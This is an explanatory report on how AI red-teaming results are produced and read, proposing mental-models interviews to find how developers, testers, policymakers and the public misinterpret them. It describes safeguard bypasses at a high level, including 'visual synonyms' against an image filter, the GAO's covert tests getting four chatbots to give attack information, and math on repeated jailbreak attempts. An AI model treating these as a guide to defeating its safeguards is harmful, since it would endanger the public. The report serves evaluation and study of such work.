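# What people believe AI red teaming shows: eliciting and correcting divergent readings of its results

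## What AI red teaming is and who reads its results

AI red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to make an AI system fail. Testers may try to persuade a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon, or get an image generator to produce sexual images it should refuse to make. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and some continue afterwards. Many publish some of the results in a "system card", a document about how the company built and tested the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review backed by about thirty governments, describes this as common practice.

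Most people who read a system card took no part in the tests. They have to work out from a few sentences how much the testers tried, what it means if they found nothing, and how much risk remains. Developers, external testers, policymakers and members of the public can read the same sentences and reach different conclusions, some of which the tests do not support.

### From war games to chatbots

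The term "red teaming" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. Red teams later went beyond playing the enemy and began to question their own side. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan.

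The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an outsider would. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. Today's security red teams may also try to get into an organisation's buildings or send its staff fraudulent emails.

According to Majumdar and colleagues, few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted a large public exercise. Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies practise a narrower form of red teaming than they should. In their view, a red team should ask what an organisation has overlooked, starting before anyone builds anything, whereas AI companies mostly check a finished model for bad outputs. They use this history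 to argue for a wider practice of their own design, but it suggests one way people could misread results. An official who knows red teams from defence planning might assume that the testers challenged the whole project, when they spent their time entering prompts.

### How an exercise runs

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Its staff describe the procedure in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* by Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024).

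They begin by choosing what to test and whom to recruit. They base this choice on a threat model, a statement of who might do what harm, to whom and by what means. The company gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, among other areas, for the language model GPT-4, but was more concerned with misleading and biased images for DALL-E 3. Employees usually make the first selection because they have seen the early test results, and the outside experts then narrow or extend it.

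Red teaming results also depend on which version of the system is tested. Testing an early model without safeguards shows what the model can do, but customers will never use it in that state. A late version with safeguards is closer to the product but may still lack the monitoring and account bans that operate after launch. Only the released system is the complete product, and by then the public is using it too.

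The company then gives the testers an interface, instructions and a form for their records. A typical record contains the prompt, the output, the category of harm, a rating (such as low, medium or high) and the tester's reasons for the rating. Finally, employees review the records and decide which outputs break the company's policies. Ahmad and colleagues call this a key challenge, because existing policies don't cover some outputs and the company must decide whether to write new ones.

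Good red-teaming records can be reused to build automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used the red team's prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request.

Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for this procedure: to discover new risks, to stress-test safeguards, to bring in expertise that the company lacks, and to get an independent assessment. As an example of the first, testers of the voice model GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. As an example of the second, testers of DALL-E got past the filter on sexual images by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the filter before launch. The fourth reason is harder to accept. Outside testers reduce the conflict of interest,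 but the company still sets the initial direction of their testing and makes the final decision on which of their records count as a problem. Ahmad and colleagues also write that red teaming is no "panacea", partly because a system can change soon after it is tested.

The attackers can be people, programs or both. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early manual exercise at the AI company Anthropic with 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Each worker held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Roughly 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the 38,961 attacks collected.

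*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) explains that automated red teaming usually has three parts: an attack model writes the prompts, the target system answers them, and a judge model decides whether each answer counts as a failure. This process can make far more attempts than a group of people can, but each success it reports is only as reliable as the judge model. In mixed exercises, people write the first prompts and a program generates more from them.

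The results come in a few basic forms. A *finding* is a failure that testers produced and recorded. A *clean result* is a test, or a category within a test, that ended with no findings. An *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that produced the unwanted behaviour, under a stated method of attack and scoring. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming traditionally produced qualitative information about weak points, but that people increasingly use it to produce numbers. The scorer may be a human expert, another language model, or a simple program that searches the output for certain words.

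### Benchmarks, capability tests and audits

Red teaming is easy to confuse with other kinds of testing, and companies often report several of them in the same document.

A benchmark gives every model the same questions so that scores are comparable, while a red team changes its attack in response to what the system does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a key advantage, since testers can design inputs for a particular system and look for its worst behaviour. But this also means that the attempts are not a sample of ordinary use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes red teaming as "adversarial rather than population-representative".

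A capability test measures whether a model has some dangerous knowledge or skill, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Red teamers more often test whether someone can get past the safeguards to use it. A model's capabilities and safeguards can vary independently, so testing one does not establish the strength of the other. The two kinds of testing overlap in practice. OpenAI, for example, asks its red teamers about scientific capabilities as well as refusals.

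An audit is less like red teaming. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A red team attacks a system, and withstanding the attack does not normally mean that the system meets a standard. Long before chatbots, the security writers Wood and Duggan warned that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about their weaknesses. Calling the exercise an audit would not make the result much firmer at present, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI auditing as "developing but still immature".

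### A disputed term

People use these terms more loosely than these distinctions suggest. The best-known official definition of AI red teaming, in President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The order says that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do this "most often", so the definition also allows red teaming without an adversary. The flaws could be security holes, discriminatory outputs or unforeseen behaviour.

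Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected that the order's definition was much broader than the usual meaning in security. They read the order as making red teaming an umbrella term that arguably included penetration tests, bug bounties and automated scans, each of which works differently. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the law firm Wiley reported in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). In April 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) registered a project for a specification on AI red teaming, whose scope lists definitions and terminology first.

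Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) provide the fullest evidence of disagreement in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They examined six exercises that companies and others had made public, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found that practice differed in four ways.

- **Purpose.** Some exercises had a specific target, such as risks to national security. More of them had a broad one, such as "harmful" behaviour in general, and testers with little time then tended to return to whatever was easy to break.
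- **Artifact.** Testers might attack the bare model, or a version with its safeguards in place. Most worked through an ordinary programming interface; some experts received versions without guardrails.
- **Setting.** Crowdworkers and members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Two of the companies wrote of red teaming that lasted six or seven months before release.
- **Resulting decisions.** All six exercises turned up problematic behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Only three shared specific examples with the public. It was often difficult to tell whether the developer had dealt with the risks.

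So "the model underwent red teaming" can describe half an hour of work by a crowdworker or half a year of work by specialists. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) included the finding that red-teaming practices diverge, and its 2026 edition still cites research that casts doubt on whether red teaming gives reliable and reproducible results.

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people more than they protect them. This criticism applies only to the use of the term to quiet regulators and other worried parties. They also report that in all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They acknowledge that they could study only what companies had disclosed, and that companies may do better work in private.

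Feffer and colleagues also suggest, in a remark that has had less attention, that red teaming may be much more qualitative, subjective and exploratory than outsiders realise. If so, part of the problem is what readers believe. But Feffer and colleagues infer this from policy recommendations that treat red teaming as a settled best practice. They did not ask readers what they thought a red team had done.

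### Four groups of readers

Developers read the results to decide what to fix and whether to release. Many large companies have published safety frameworks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these commonly require an analysis of the risk that remains with safeguards in place, or a structured argument that the system is safe enough with them. Red teaming often informs that analysis. Developers usually have the full records as well as the summary.

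External testers know their own part of the exercise well but may know little about the rest. They have to decide whether a weakness is serious enough to pursue, whether to test a fix with another attack, and whether the published account describes their work fairly. Feffer and colleagues think outsiders may be more willing than employees to recommend blocking a release, but outsiders often have no power to block it.

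Policymakers decide what to ask of companies and whether to accept what the companies provide. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order for the government to review new models with the companies' voluntary cooperation (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). Under such an arrangement, officials need to judge whether a company's tests are enough or whether the government should run more.

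Members of the public decide whether to use a system, what to tell it, and whether to let their children use it. Most will learn about red-team results from a news story or a company's announcement. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders bear the consequences of these systems but have little ability to scrutinise them, and they include investors and insurers among the people who need a reliable way to check that the promised safeguards exist. An engineer can act on a single finding by fixing the flaw, but a parent who reads about it has to guess what it implies for the rest of the system.

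The following statement is invented, but a short summary of a red-team exercise could plausibly read like this:

> Twelve external testers probed the chat model for two weeks. In one category of harm, 520 prompts drew no harmful output. In another, testers found one way past the safeguards, which was fixed. No critical issues remain.

Each of the four sentences invites a different inference.

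## How researchers elicit mental models of a risk

Finding out which inferences readers draw takes more than a survey question. Suppose researchers asked people whether the chat model in that statement is safe. Someone who thinks the testers tried every possible attack might say yes, and so might someone who thinks a chatbot can't do much harm, but only the first has misunderstood the test.

In the 1990s, a group at Carnegie Mellon University developed a way to tell such answers apart, which they called the mental models approach. A mental model is the set of linked beliefs a person uses to explain how something works and what follows from it. The standard handbook, *Risk Communication* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2002), covers applications to radon in homes, climate change, HIV and nuclear power sources in spacecraft. It is meant as "a field guide rather than a cookbook", and later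 researchers have often dropped or merged steps.

### The steps of the method

Researchers begin by drawing an influence diagram of what experts know about the risk, called the expert model. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff, 2023) describes an influence diagram as a set of factors linked by arrows. An arrow means that knowing one factor should change what you predict about the other. For example, an arrow would run from a person's age to their chance of severe COVID-19.

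The material for the diagram can come from interviews with experts or from published research. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* combines two ways of drawing it. One is to follow the causal chain from exposure to effect. The other, the "assembly method", is to list all the relevant factors and then work out how they connect.

Researchers need most of the diagram before they write the interview questions, because it guides the topics they cover, but they try to keep it out of the conversation. In the handbook's chapter on *Mental Models Interviews*, the stated goal is to get people to talk as much as possible while imposing as little as possible of anyone else's ideas and terminology. The interviewer therefore starts with a very general request and becomes more specific later. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017), in *Informing public perceptions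 about climate change*, give the example of a 1994 study that opened with "Tell me all about the issue of climate change". Interviewers ask people to explain what they have said, and keep a neutral tone even when an answer is plainly wrong.

An interview of this kind takes 30 to 90 minutes, and someone then has to transcribe and code it. Researchers usually stop after 10 to 15 interviews, when new interviewees stop raising new ideas.

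Researchers code the answers by matching each statement to a part of the expert model, and they create new codes for statements that match nothing. A Norwegian team did this in *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information*, then listed the public's beliefs beside the health institute's key messages in a table.

A dozen interviews can show that a belief exists but not how common it is, so the next step is a survey. The survey works best when it uses the interviewees' own words. In the 1994 climate interviews, people talked as if anything good for the environment, such as recycling, would help limit climate change. A follow-up survey found the same confusion in a larger sample. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin think the survey would probably have left out questions about this confusion without the earlier interviews.

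Researchers wait until then to draft a text. They concentrate on the common misunderstandings that affect people's decisions and leave out much of what the experts know. Members of the audience think aloud as they read the draft, and experts check that the simpler wording is still accurate. Ideally, the researchers finish with a trial that randomly assigns people to read the new text or something else.

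### Two studies

Few studies go through the whole cycle. Claassen, Hartmann and Wuijts (2021) did so for drinking water in the Netherlands in *How to Address Consumers' Concerns and Information Needs*. Tests had found traces of GenX, a group of industrial chemicals, in tap water at levels the authorities considered safe. The authorities had to explain a result that sounded bad without alarming or misleading people, a problem similar to that of reporting red-team results.

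The team built its expert model in two workshops with water companies, industry and public authorities. It then held 15 short interviews at a science event and 13 longer ones by telephone. Some interviewees thought that safe water contains no contaminants. Most didn't know how the water is monitored or what a safety limit means. The researchers rewrote an official web page to address these points, tried it on 21 people, and then randomly assigned 510 people to the old page, the new page, or the new page with an infographic.

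Concern about cancer-causing substances rose in all the groups, but less among people who read the new page. The infographic made no measurable difference. The choice of page also did not affect whether people accepted the official limits or planned to drink the water.

This is a modest success, though not quite one at improving understanding. The researchers tested what people knew before they read anything, and afterwards measured how they rated the text, how worried they were and what they accepted. People can become less worried without becoming better informed. This matters for a red-team report because a company could easily write a summary that reassures readers by leaving things out.

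The Dutch data also suggest that knowledge may not be the main influence on people's reactions. People with more prior trust in the authorities tended to perceive less risk from GenX (a correlation of −0.45). Knowledge about water safety had a weaker correlation with perceived risk (−0.14).

Researchers can also compare groups without treating any of them as the standard. *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024) reports interviews in New Zealand with 11 scientists, 10 professionals with some scientific background (such as planners and emergency managers) and 10 lay people. The interviewers asked, "Thinking about natural hazards science, where do you think uncertainty comes from?" Each participant wrote ideas on sticky notes, grouped the notes, and drew lines between groups that seemed related.

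| Group | Notes per person | Groups of notes | Links drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 22.3 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Professionals | 21.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Scientists | 18.8 | 5.5 | 6.9 |

The lay people had at least as many ideas as the scientists but drew far fewer connections between them. Some simply said that everything was related. Scientists brought up the limits of their computer models, which no lay person mentioned. Only the lay people treated trust as a separate topic, discussing whether they could rely on the research institute, the government, the media or individual scientists. The other two groups mentioned trust only in passing.

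Each group had about ten people, so the averages are only suggestive. The researchers also found some of the lay people through their own social networks, and they combined the individual maps into each group's overall map themselves. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when studying red-team reports, because an expert model drawn up by engineers might leave out trust, and interviewers could then miss what matters most to the public.

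### Does it improve understanding?

Boase and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, searched in February 2014 for studies that had tested a text or video made with this method. They found over 100 papers that used the method, but only 12 had developed a communication and evaluated it. All 12 reported a benefit on at least one measure. Eleven measured knowledge, and most of these found an improvement.

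The evidence for the method is limited. Only five of the 12 studies assigned people at random, and only four tested the material on its intended audience. Often the same researchers wrote both the material and the quiz, so the quiz might cover facts that appeared only in their version. Studies that found no benefit may also have gone unpublished. Boase and colleagues seem right to conclude that the method "might indeed be a useful framework" and to call for more randomised trials comparing it with other ways of developing a text.

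One of the better trials suggests that a knowledge quiz can fail to detect a difference in health outcomes. Researchers made a video about sexually transmitted disease for young women and compared it with written material, including a book with the same content. The groups did not differ significantly in knowledge, but six months later, women who had received the written material were twice as likely to have a diagnosed infection as women who had watched the video. The format may explain some of this, since only one group watched a video.

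*The Limits of Science Communication?* (2023), a published reply to Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, raises another objection, that the method cannot scale to the general public because it depends on close contact between scientists and their audience. The interviews do require close contact, but researchers don't need to interview everyone who will read the result. The reply's stronger point is that some audiences hold fixed and opposed views, as with climate change, and a better-worded text may have little effect on them.

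### When to ask experts for probabilities

Open-ended interviews are a poor way to get a number. An official might need to know how likely it is that someone will get past a model's safeguards within six months of its release. The better tool for that is structured expert elicitation. M. Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines this as seeking carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity in their field, often in the form of probability distributions. (Morgan, an engineer, is also the first author of the mental models handbook.)

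The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* sets out the necessary steps for eliciting expert judgments. The organisers define the question precisely, choose suitable experts and decide how the experts will express their probabilities. The experts review the evidence and give their judgments under a procedure that counters known biases, above all overconfidence. The organisers then record the experts' reasons as well as their probabilities.

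Researchers can deal with experts' overconfidence in several ways. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert gives a best guess and an interval, using a question format designed to counter overconfidence. The researchers use the answers to estimate how much language models of different abilities would add to a given risk. In the Classical Model, organisers include questions whose answers they already know and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), this technique was a key aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. For red teaming, the test questions could perhaps be about older models whose weaknesses have since been discovered.

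Specialists disagree about how far expert judgment can be quantified. The food safety authority holds in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* that experts can quantify any well-defined question if there is at least some relevant evidence. Morgan is more cautious in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), distinguishing topics where experts know enough to make informed predictions from topics where nobody does. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* suggests that probabilities may not always capture what experts know. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* compared the available procedures and found little empirical evidence for almost any of the choices involved.

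Elicitation is the better tool when experts have relevant experience and the question has a definite answer they could eventually check. They could check the answer to "Will an outside group publish a working attack on this model within six months?" but not to "How safe is this model?" We learn much less about ordinary readers this way. If a parent puts the chance of harm at 5%, we still don't know what the parent thinks the testers did.

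Morgan warns against treating expert elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science, so a company should not use it to save money. If two weeks of testing was too little, experts' guesses about what a third week would have found are a poor replacement for more testing.

### Applying the method to the example report

The end point of the expert model for the invented statement about twelve testers and 520 prompts would be residual risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of the harm that remains in actual use. A researcher using the assembly method can start with a list of factors.

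- The flaws in the system
- The version that the testers attacked, and any changes since
- The testers' skills, time, tools and access
- The harms, users and kinds of attack that they sampled
- The rule for deciding whether an output was harmful
- The fix, and whether anyone attacked the system again afterwards
- Other protections, such as monitoring and account bans
- The people who will use or attack the released system, and what they want from it

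In the diagram, arrows run from the system's flaws, the testers' abilities, the choice of attacks and the scoring rule to what the testers found. Another arrow runs from the findings to the fix, and another from the fix to the flaws that are left. Those flaws, the other protections and the behaviour of real users determine the residual risk. Majumdar and colleagues would add whether the testers came from varied communities, since a weakness may show up only for some groups of users.

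The statement covers only a few of these factors: the number of testers, the length of the exercise and the number of prompts in one category. It leaves out which version the testers attacked, who scored the outputs and whether anyone tested the fix. Readers have to guess the rest, and researchers can use the interviews to find out what they guess. The diagram is a first sketch, and a real study would need a panel of experts to correct it.

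An interviewer could hand someone the statement and ask these questions in order:

1. Please read this and tell me everything that comes to mind.
2. What do you think the testers did during the two weeks?
3. What, if anything, do you take from the sentence about the 520 prompts?
4. What, if anything, do you take from the sentence about the way past the safeguards?
5. What do you think happened between finding the problem and fixing it?
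6. How would you put "no critical issues remain" in your own words?
7. What, if anything, would you do after reading this? What else would you want to know first?
8. Who do you imagine wrote this, and does that make any difference to you?

"Do you think 520 prompts were enough?" would be a worse question because it suggests that the number might be too small. The question about the writer comes last for a similar reason. If people raise the company's motives before anyone asks, as the lay people in New Zealand raised trust, the researchers learn that people were already thinking about them.

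Here are two invented answers, put together from several points in an interview. A parent might say:

> Twelve people for two weeks, so they'll have tried pretty much everything. And nothing came up in 520 goes, so that side of it is safe. I don't trust these companies, mind you. They only tell us the good bits.

A government official might say:

> If it didn't fail in 520 prompts, it fails less than once in 520. I assume they attacked it again after the fix. I'd take "critical" to mean anything that could get someone hurt. But I still wouldn't allow it in schools, because one bad answer to a child is too many.

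Most of this matches something in the sketch. The parent has a belief about which attacks the testers sampled ("pretty much everything") and draws a conclusion about the system's flaws ("that side of it is safe"). The official talks about the failure rate and the testing of the fix. But the sketch has no factor for the parent's remark that companies publish only the good results. The coder would give that remark a new code, and the researchers should add the company's choice of what to publish to the expert model, since it affects what anyone can conclude from the statement. The official's view on schools doesn't match anything either, because it is a judgement about how much risk to accept. Adding a factor to the diagram would not settle whether that judgement is right.

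### When the experts disagree

The main objection to the method is that researchers measure everyone else against the experts. Boase and colleagues note that this assumes experts' models are technically more accurate than the public's. That assumption is reasonable for radon, where physicists and doctors broadly agree, but less so for AI red teaming, where practitioners differ even about what the exercise is for, as Feffer and colleagues showed.

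The experts may not be in contact with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics and used a language model to score how far each engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. A paper can be classed this way just because it is about something else, so the figure doesn't measure disagreement. But it suggests that a panel drawn from one field could leave out factors that the other considers obvious.

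Official documents don't solve the problem. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* of two flame retardants notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than consensus reports suggest. The Norwegian pandemic researchers based their expert model on the public health institute's own web pages, which made sense for finding out whether its messages had got through. If researchers did the same with a company's system card, they would count anyone who doubted the company as mistaken.

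Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin say that when researchers build a model of a contested topic, the panel must include experts with opposing views, who should be able to speak confidentially. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff also expect the interviews to correct experts' mistakes. They describe a study in Kenya of a chemical dip that would have made poultry safer to eat. The experts had not realised that consumers were afraid of the chemicals and so didn't want treated birds.

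This helps, but researchers would still need to decide which differences from the expert model count as errors. For red-team results, sorting these differences into five kinds is useful.

| Where people differ | Example from the invented answers | Can it be a misconception? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of words | "Critical" means anything that could get someone hurt | Only if it leads to a false belief about the test |
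| Facts of the test | The testers tried pretty much everything; they attacked the system again after the fix | Yes, if the records show otherwise |
| Inference | No failures in 520 prompts means a failure rate below one in 520 | Yes, if the reasoning is invalid |
| Trust or prior belief | Companies publish only the good results | No |
| Tolerance for risk | One bad answer to a child is too many | No |

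In this scheme, a misconception is a belief that conflicts with the facts of the test or with valid inference from them, whether or not most experts hold it. The official's arithmetic is wrong because a system that fails once in every 520 attempts on average would still get through 520 independent attempts without a failure about 37% of the time. By contrast, an expert who would release the model and a parent who wouldn't let a child near it may agree about everything in the test and differ only in how much risk they accept.

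Some answers are harder to code because a difference over words can hide a difference over facts, so the interviewer has to ask what the person means first. Experts have this problem too. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* describes workshops on threats to New Zealand bays. Afterward, the experts' answers were more consistent, partly because the terms were clearer. The experts were also less certain, which suggests that some of their earlier confidence was unwarranted.

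Trust can also rest on a factual claim. "I don't trust the company" is not a misconception, but "the testers were all employees" is, because the statement describes the testers as external. If the company has not published whether anyone attacked the system again after the fix, the official's assumption is a guess, and researchers can call it unsupported but not false.

The objection remains strongest for inferences drawn from a test. Experts can agree on every fact of the test and still disagree about what follows, such as whether a flaw in one category makes flaws in others more likely. When both sides have a reasonable case, researchers should code the question as disputed and not count either answer as an error. They will then record fewer errors, but it will be easier to justify calling them errors.

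### Has anyone done this for red-team results?

Searches on 6 December 2026 found no study that compared how developers, testers, policymakers and the public understand the same red-team results, or that checked any of these groups' readings against an expert model. There were only three searches, one for work on red-team results posted to the preprint server arXiv since June 2025, and two for uses of the mental models approach in AI, on arXiv and the wider web. They could have missed older studies, studies that use different terms, and private work by companies.

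The closest study is *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026). The researchers built a dashboard that displays the results of automated red teaming of AI psychotherapists, and showed it to three mental health professionals, two AI developers, two red teamers and two policy experts. One red teamer doubted that conversations between two AI systems could substitute for real red teaming, but changed their mind after learning that mental health professionals had approved much of the material. Learning how the test worked thus changed how this person read its results. But the researchers mainly wanted to know whether people found the dashboard useful. They did not check whether anyone drew the right conclusions from it, and they interviewed no members of the public.

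Other studies share parts of the method. In *RiskLens* (2026), people drew diagrams of how they would assess the risks of an AI product, before and after using a tool that showed them past incidents. *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models* (Ho and Goh, 2025) compared developers and the public in Singapore, but its subject was self-driving vehicles. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared academic AI experts with the public using rating scales, which can show that two groups differ but reveal little about their reasoning. Interview studies of red teamers, such as *Organization Matters* (2025), cover their work but not how others interpret the results.

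A first study would need only 40 to 60 interviews, 10 to 15 for each of the four groups, plus a survey to find out how common the beliefs are. The expert model would probably be harder to get, because a company would have to let the researchers see what its testers did.

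## What a successful attack shows

The invented statement about the chat model includes the words "testers found one way past the safeguards". A reader might conclude that the safeguards can fail, that they fail often, that someone could have been badly hurt, or that this model is worse than others. The words support only the first conclusion.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The failure can occur | One recorded failure, preferably one that somebody has reproduced |
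| It occurs at a certain rate | A count of all the attempts, a rule for what counts as an attempt, and a reason to think the attempts resemble those of real users or attackers |
| It would cause real harm | Evidence that the output is accurate, that people could not easily get the same help elsewhere, and that someone would act on it |
| This system is worse than another | Measurements of both systems that count the same thing equally accurately |

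Reproduction matters even for the first claim, because testers can misjudge an output or record the wrong version of the system. Once someone else has repeated the attack on the same version and agreed that the output is a failure, the claim is hard to dispute. Chouldechova and colleagues describe red teaming of this kind as an "existence proof". The testers look for examples of bad behaviour and don't try to measure how common it is.

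### The GAO tests

In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of covert tests that fit the definition of red teaming. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the four chatbots Americans used most in April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and labelled them A to D, without disclosing which was which.

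All four produced information GAO considered usable for an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators triggered safeguards in all four, such as refusing a request, removing information or suspending the account, but got past them with techniques GAO calls common. They then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One of the experts was a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

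According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the report, the investigators had a rule to end each test when the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. GAO called information "viable" if a person could probably carry out a plan based on it, which is different from predicting that the attack would succeed. The investigators could not verify every step, for reasons of safety and time.

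GAO also cautioned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-run comparison of the news coverage, GAO also reported that it tested each chatbot only once and that the sample was not statistically significant.

These tests are good evidence that the failure can occur. Outsiders can't reproduce them because GAO withheld the details to prevent misuse, and Anthropic told GAO it could not verify the findings. But Anthropic accepted the general point that persistent testers can make a chatbot produce harmful material (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

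### Four out of four, or three out of 325

It is harder to work out how often the safeguards fail. GAO's investigators succeeded in all four of their tests. Brinsa reports that OpenAI told GAO it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three (0.9%) that fell short of its current policies.

OpenAI did the counting itself and set the rules, but both figures could be correct because they measure different things. GAO counted whole efforts, which could include many prompts and succeeded if the investigators eventually got what they wanted, while OpenAI counted single responses. GAO's figure is closer to what a police force needs to know, because someone planning an attack can ignore the refusals and keep the answers that help.

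The same ambiguity affects attack success rates in research papers. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that papers often report the share of harmful requests for which the attackers reached their goal, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded, which the name suggests. Counting a request as a success when any of 50 attempts works gives a higher rate than allowing only one attempt, even for the same system.

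A success rate describes the attempts that testers made. Readers can treat it as a measure of the system only if they know what it is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues say that testers should specify what counts as a success, which harmful requests they are sampling from, and the conditions attackers work under, including their resources and information. Without these details, a 40% rate could reflect a very weak system or a very patient attacker.

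### Repeated attempts

Even a low success rate per attempt can give a persistent attacker a good chance of succeeding. The testing company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a 1.4% chance that one attempt will break the safeguards that keep OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from helping with chemical weapons.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra fails with probability 0.986, so the chance that 50 in a row fail is 0.986^50, or about 49%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 51%.

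Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model, has a rate of 5.7% on the same test, about four times as high. Over 50 independent attempts, its chance of at least one failure rises to 95%. Over 500, both models would almost certainly fail at least once. The difference between them therefore matters much more for an attacker who will try only a few times than for one who keeps trying.

But attempts are rarely independent. Suppose that 1.4% of attack prompts always work and the rest never do. An attacker who repeats one prompt 50 times still has only a 1.4% chance of success. Real prompts fall between this case and full independence. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled many responses to each of 100 harmful requests, some requests had almost no chance of succeeding and others had a substantial one. The mix also depended on how much randomness the model's settings allowed.

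Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chance of success on later attempts, and they can reuse attacks that have worked for others. But a company may suspend an attacker's account. The 51% is therefore a rough guide, and the true figure for a particular attacker could be higher or lower.

A contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026 shows how unevenly success can be spread. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 people succeeded, with an average of 133 breaks each. If every message had had the same independent chance, anyone who sent 1,200 would almost certainly have succeeded. Many of those who failed may have sent a few messages and given up, so we can't tell from the totals how much of the difference came from skill. But the average success rate is a poor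 guide to what a typical participant experienced.

### When one rate can be compared with another

People often use attack success rates to rank systems or attack methods. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these rankings are unsound, and give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful.

They call the first *conceptual coherence*, which requires the two rates to estimate comparable quantities. In a medical trial, it would make no sense to compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Yet one paper compared the success rate of a method that had 392 chances at each request (89%) with that of a method that had one chance (31%). A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

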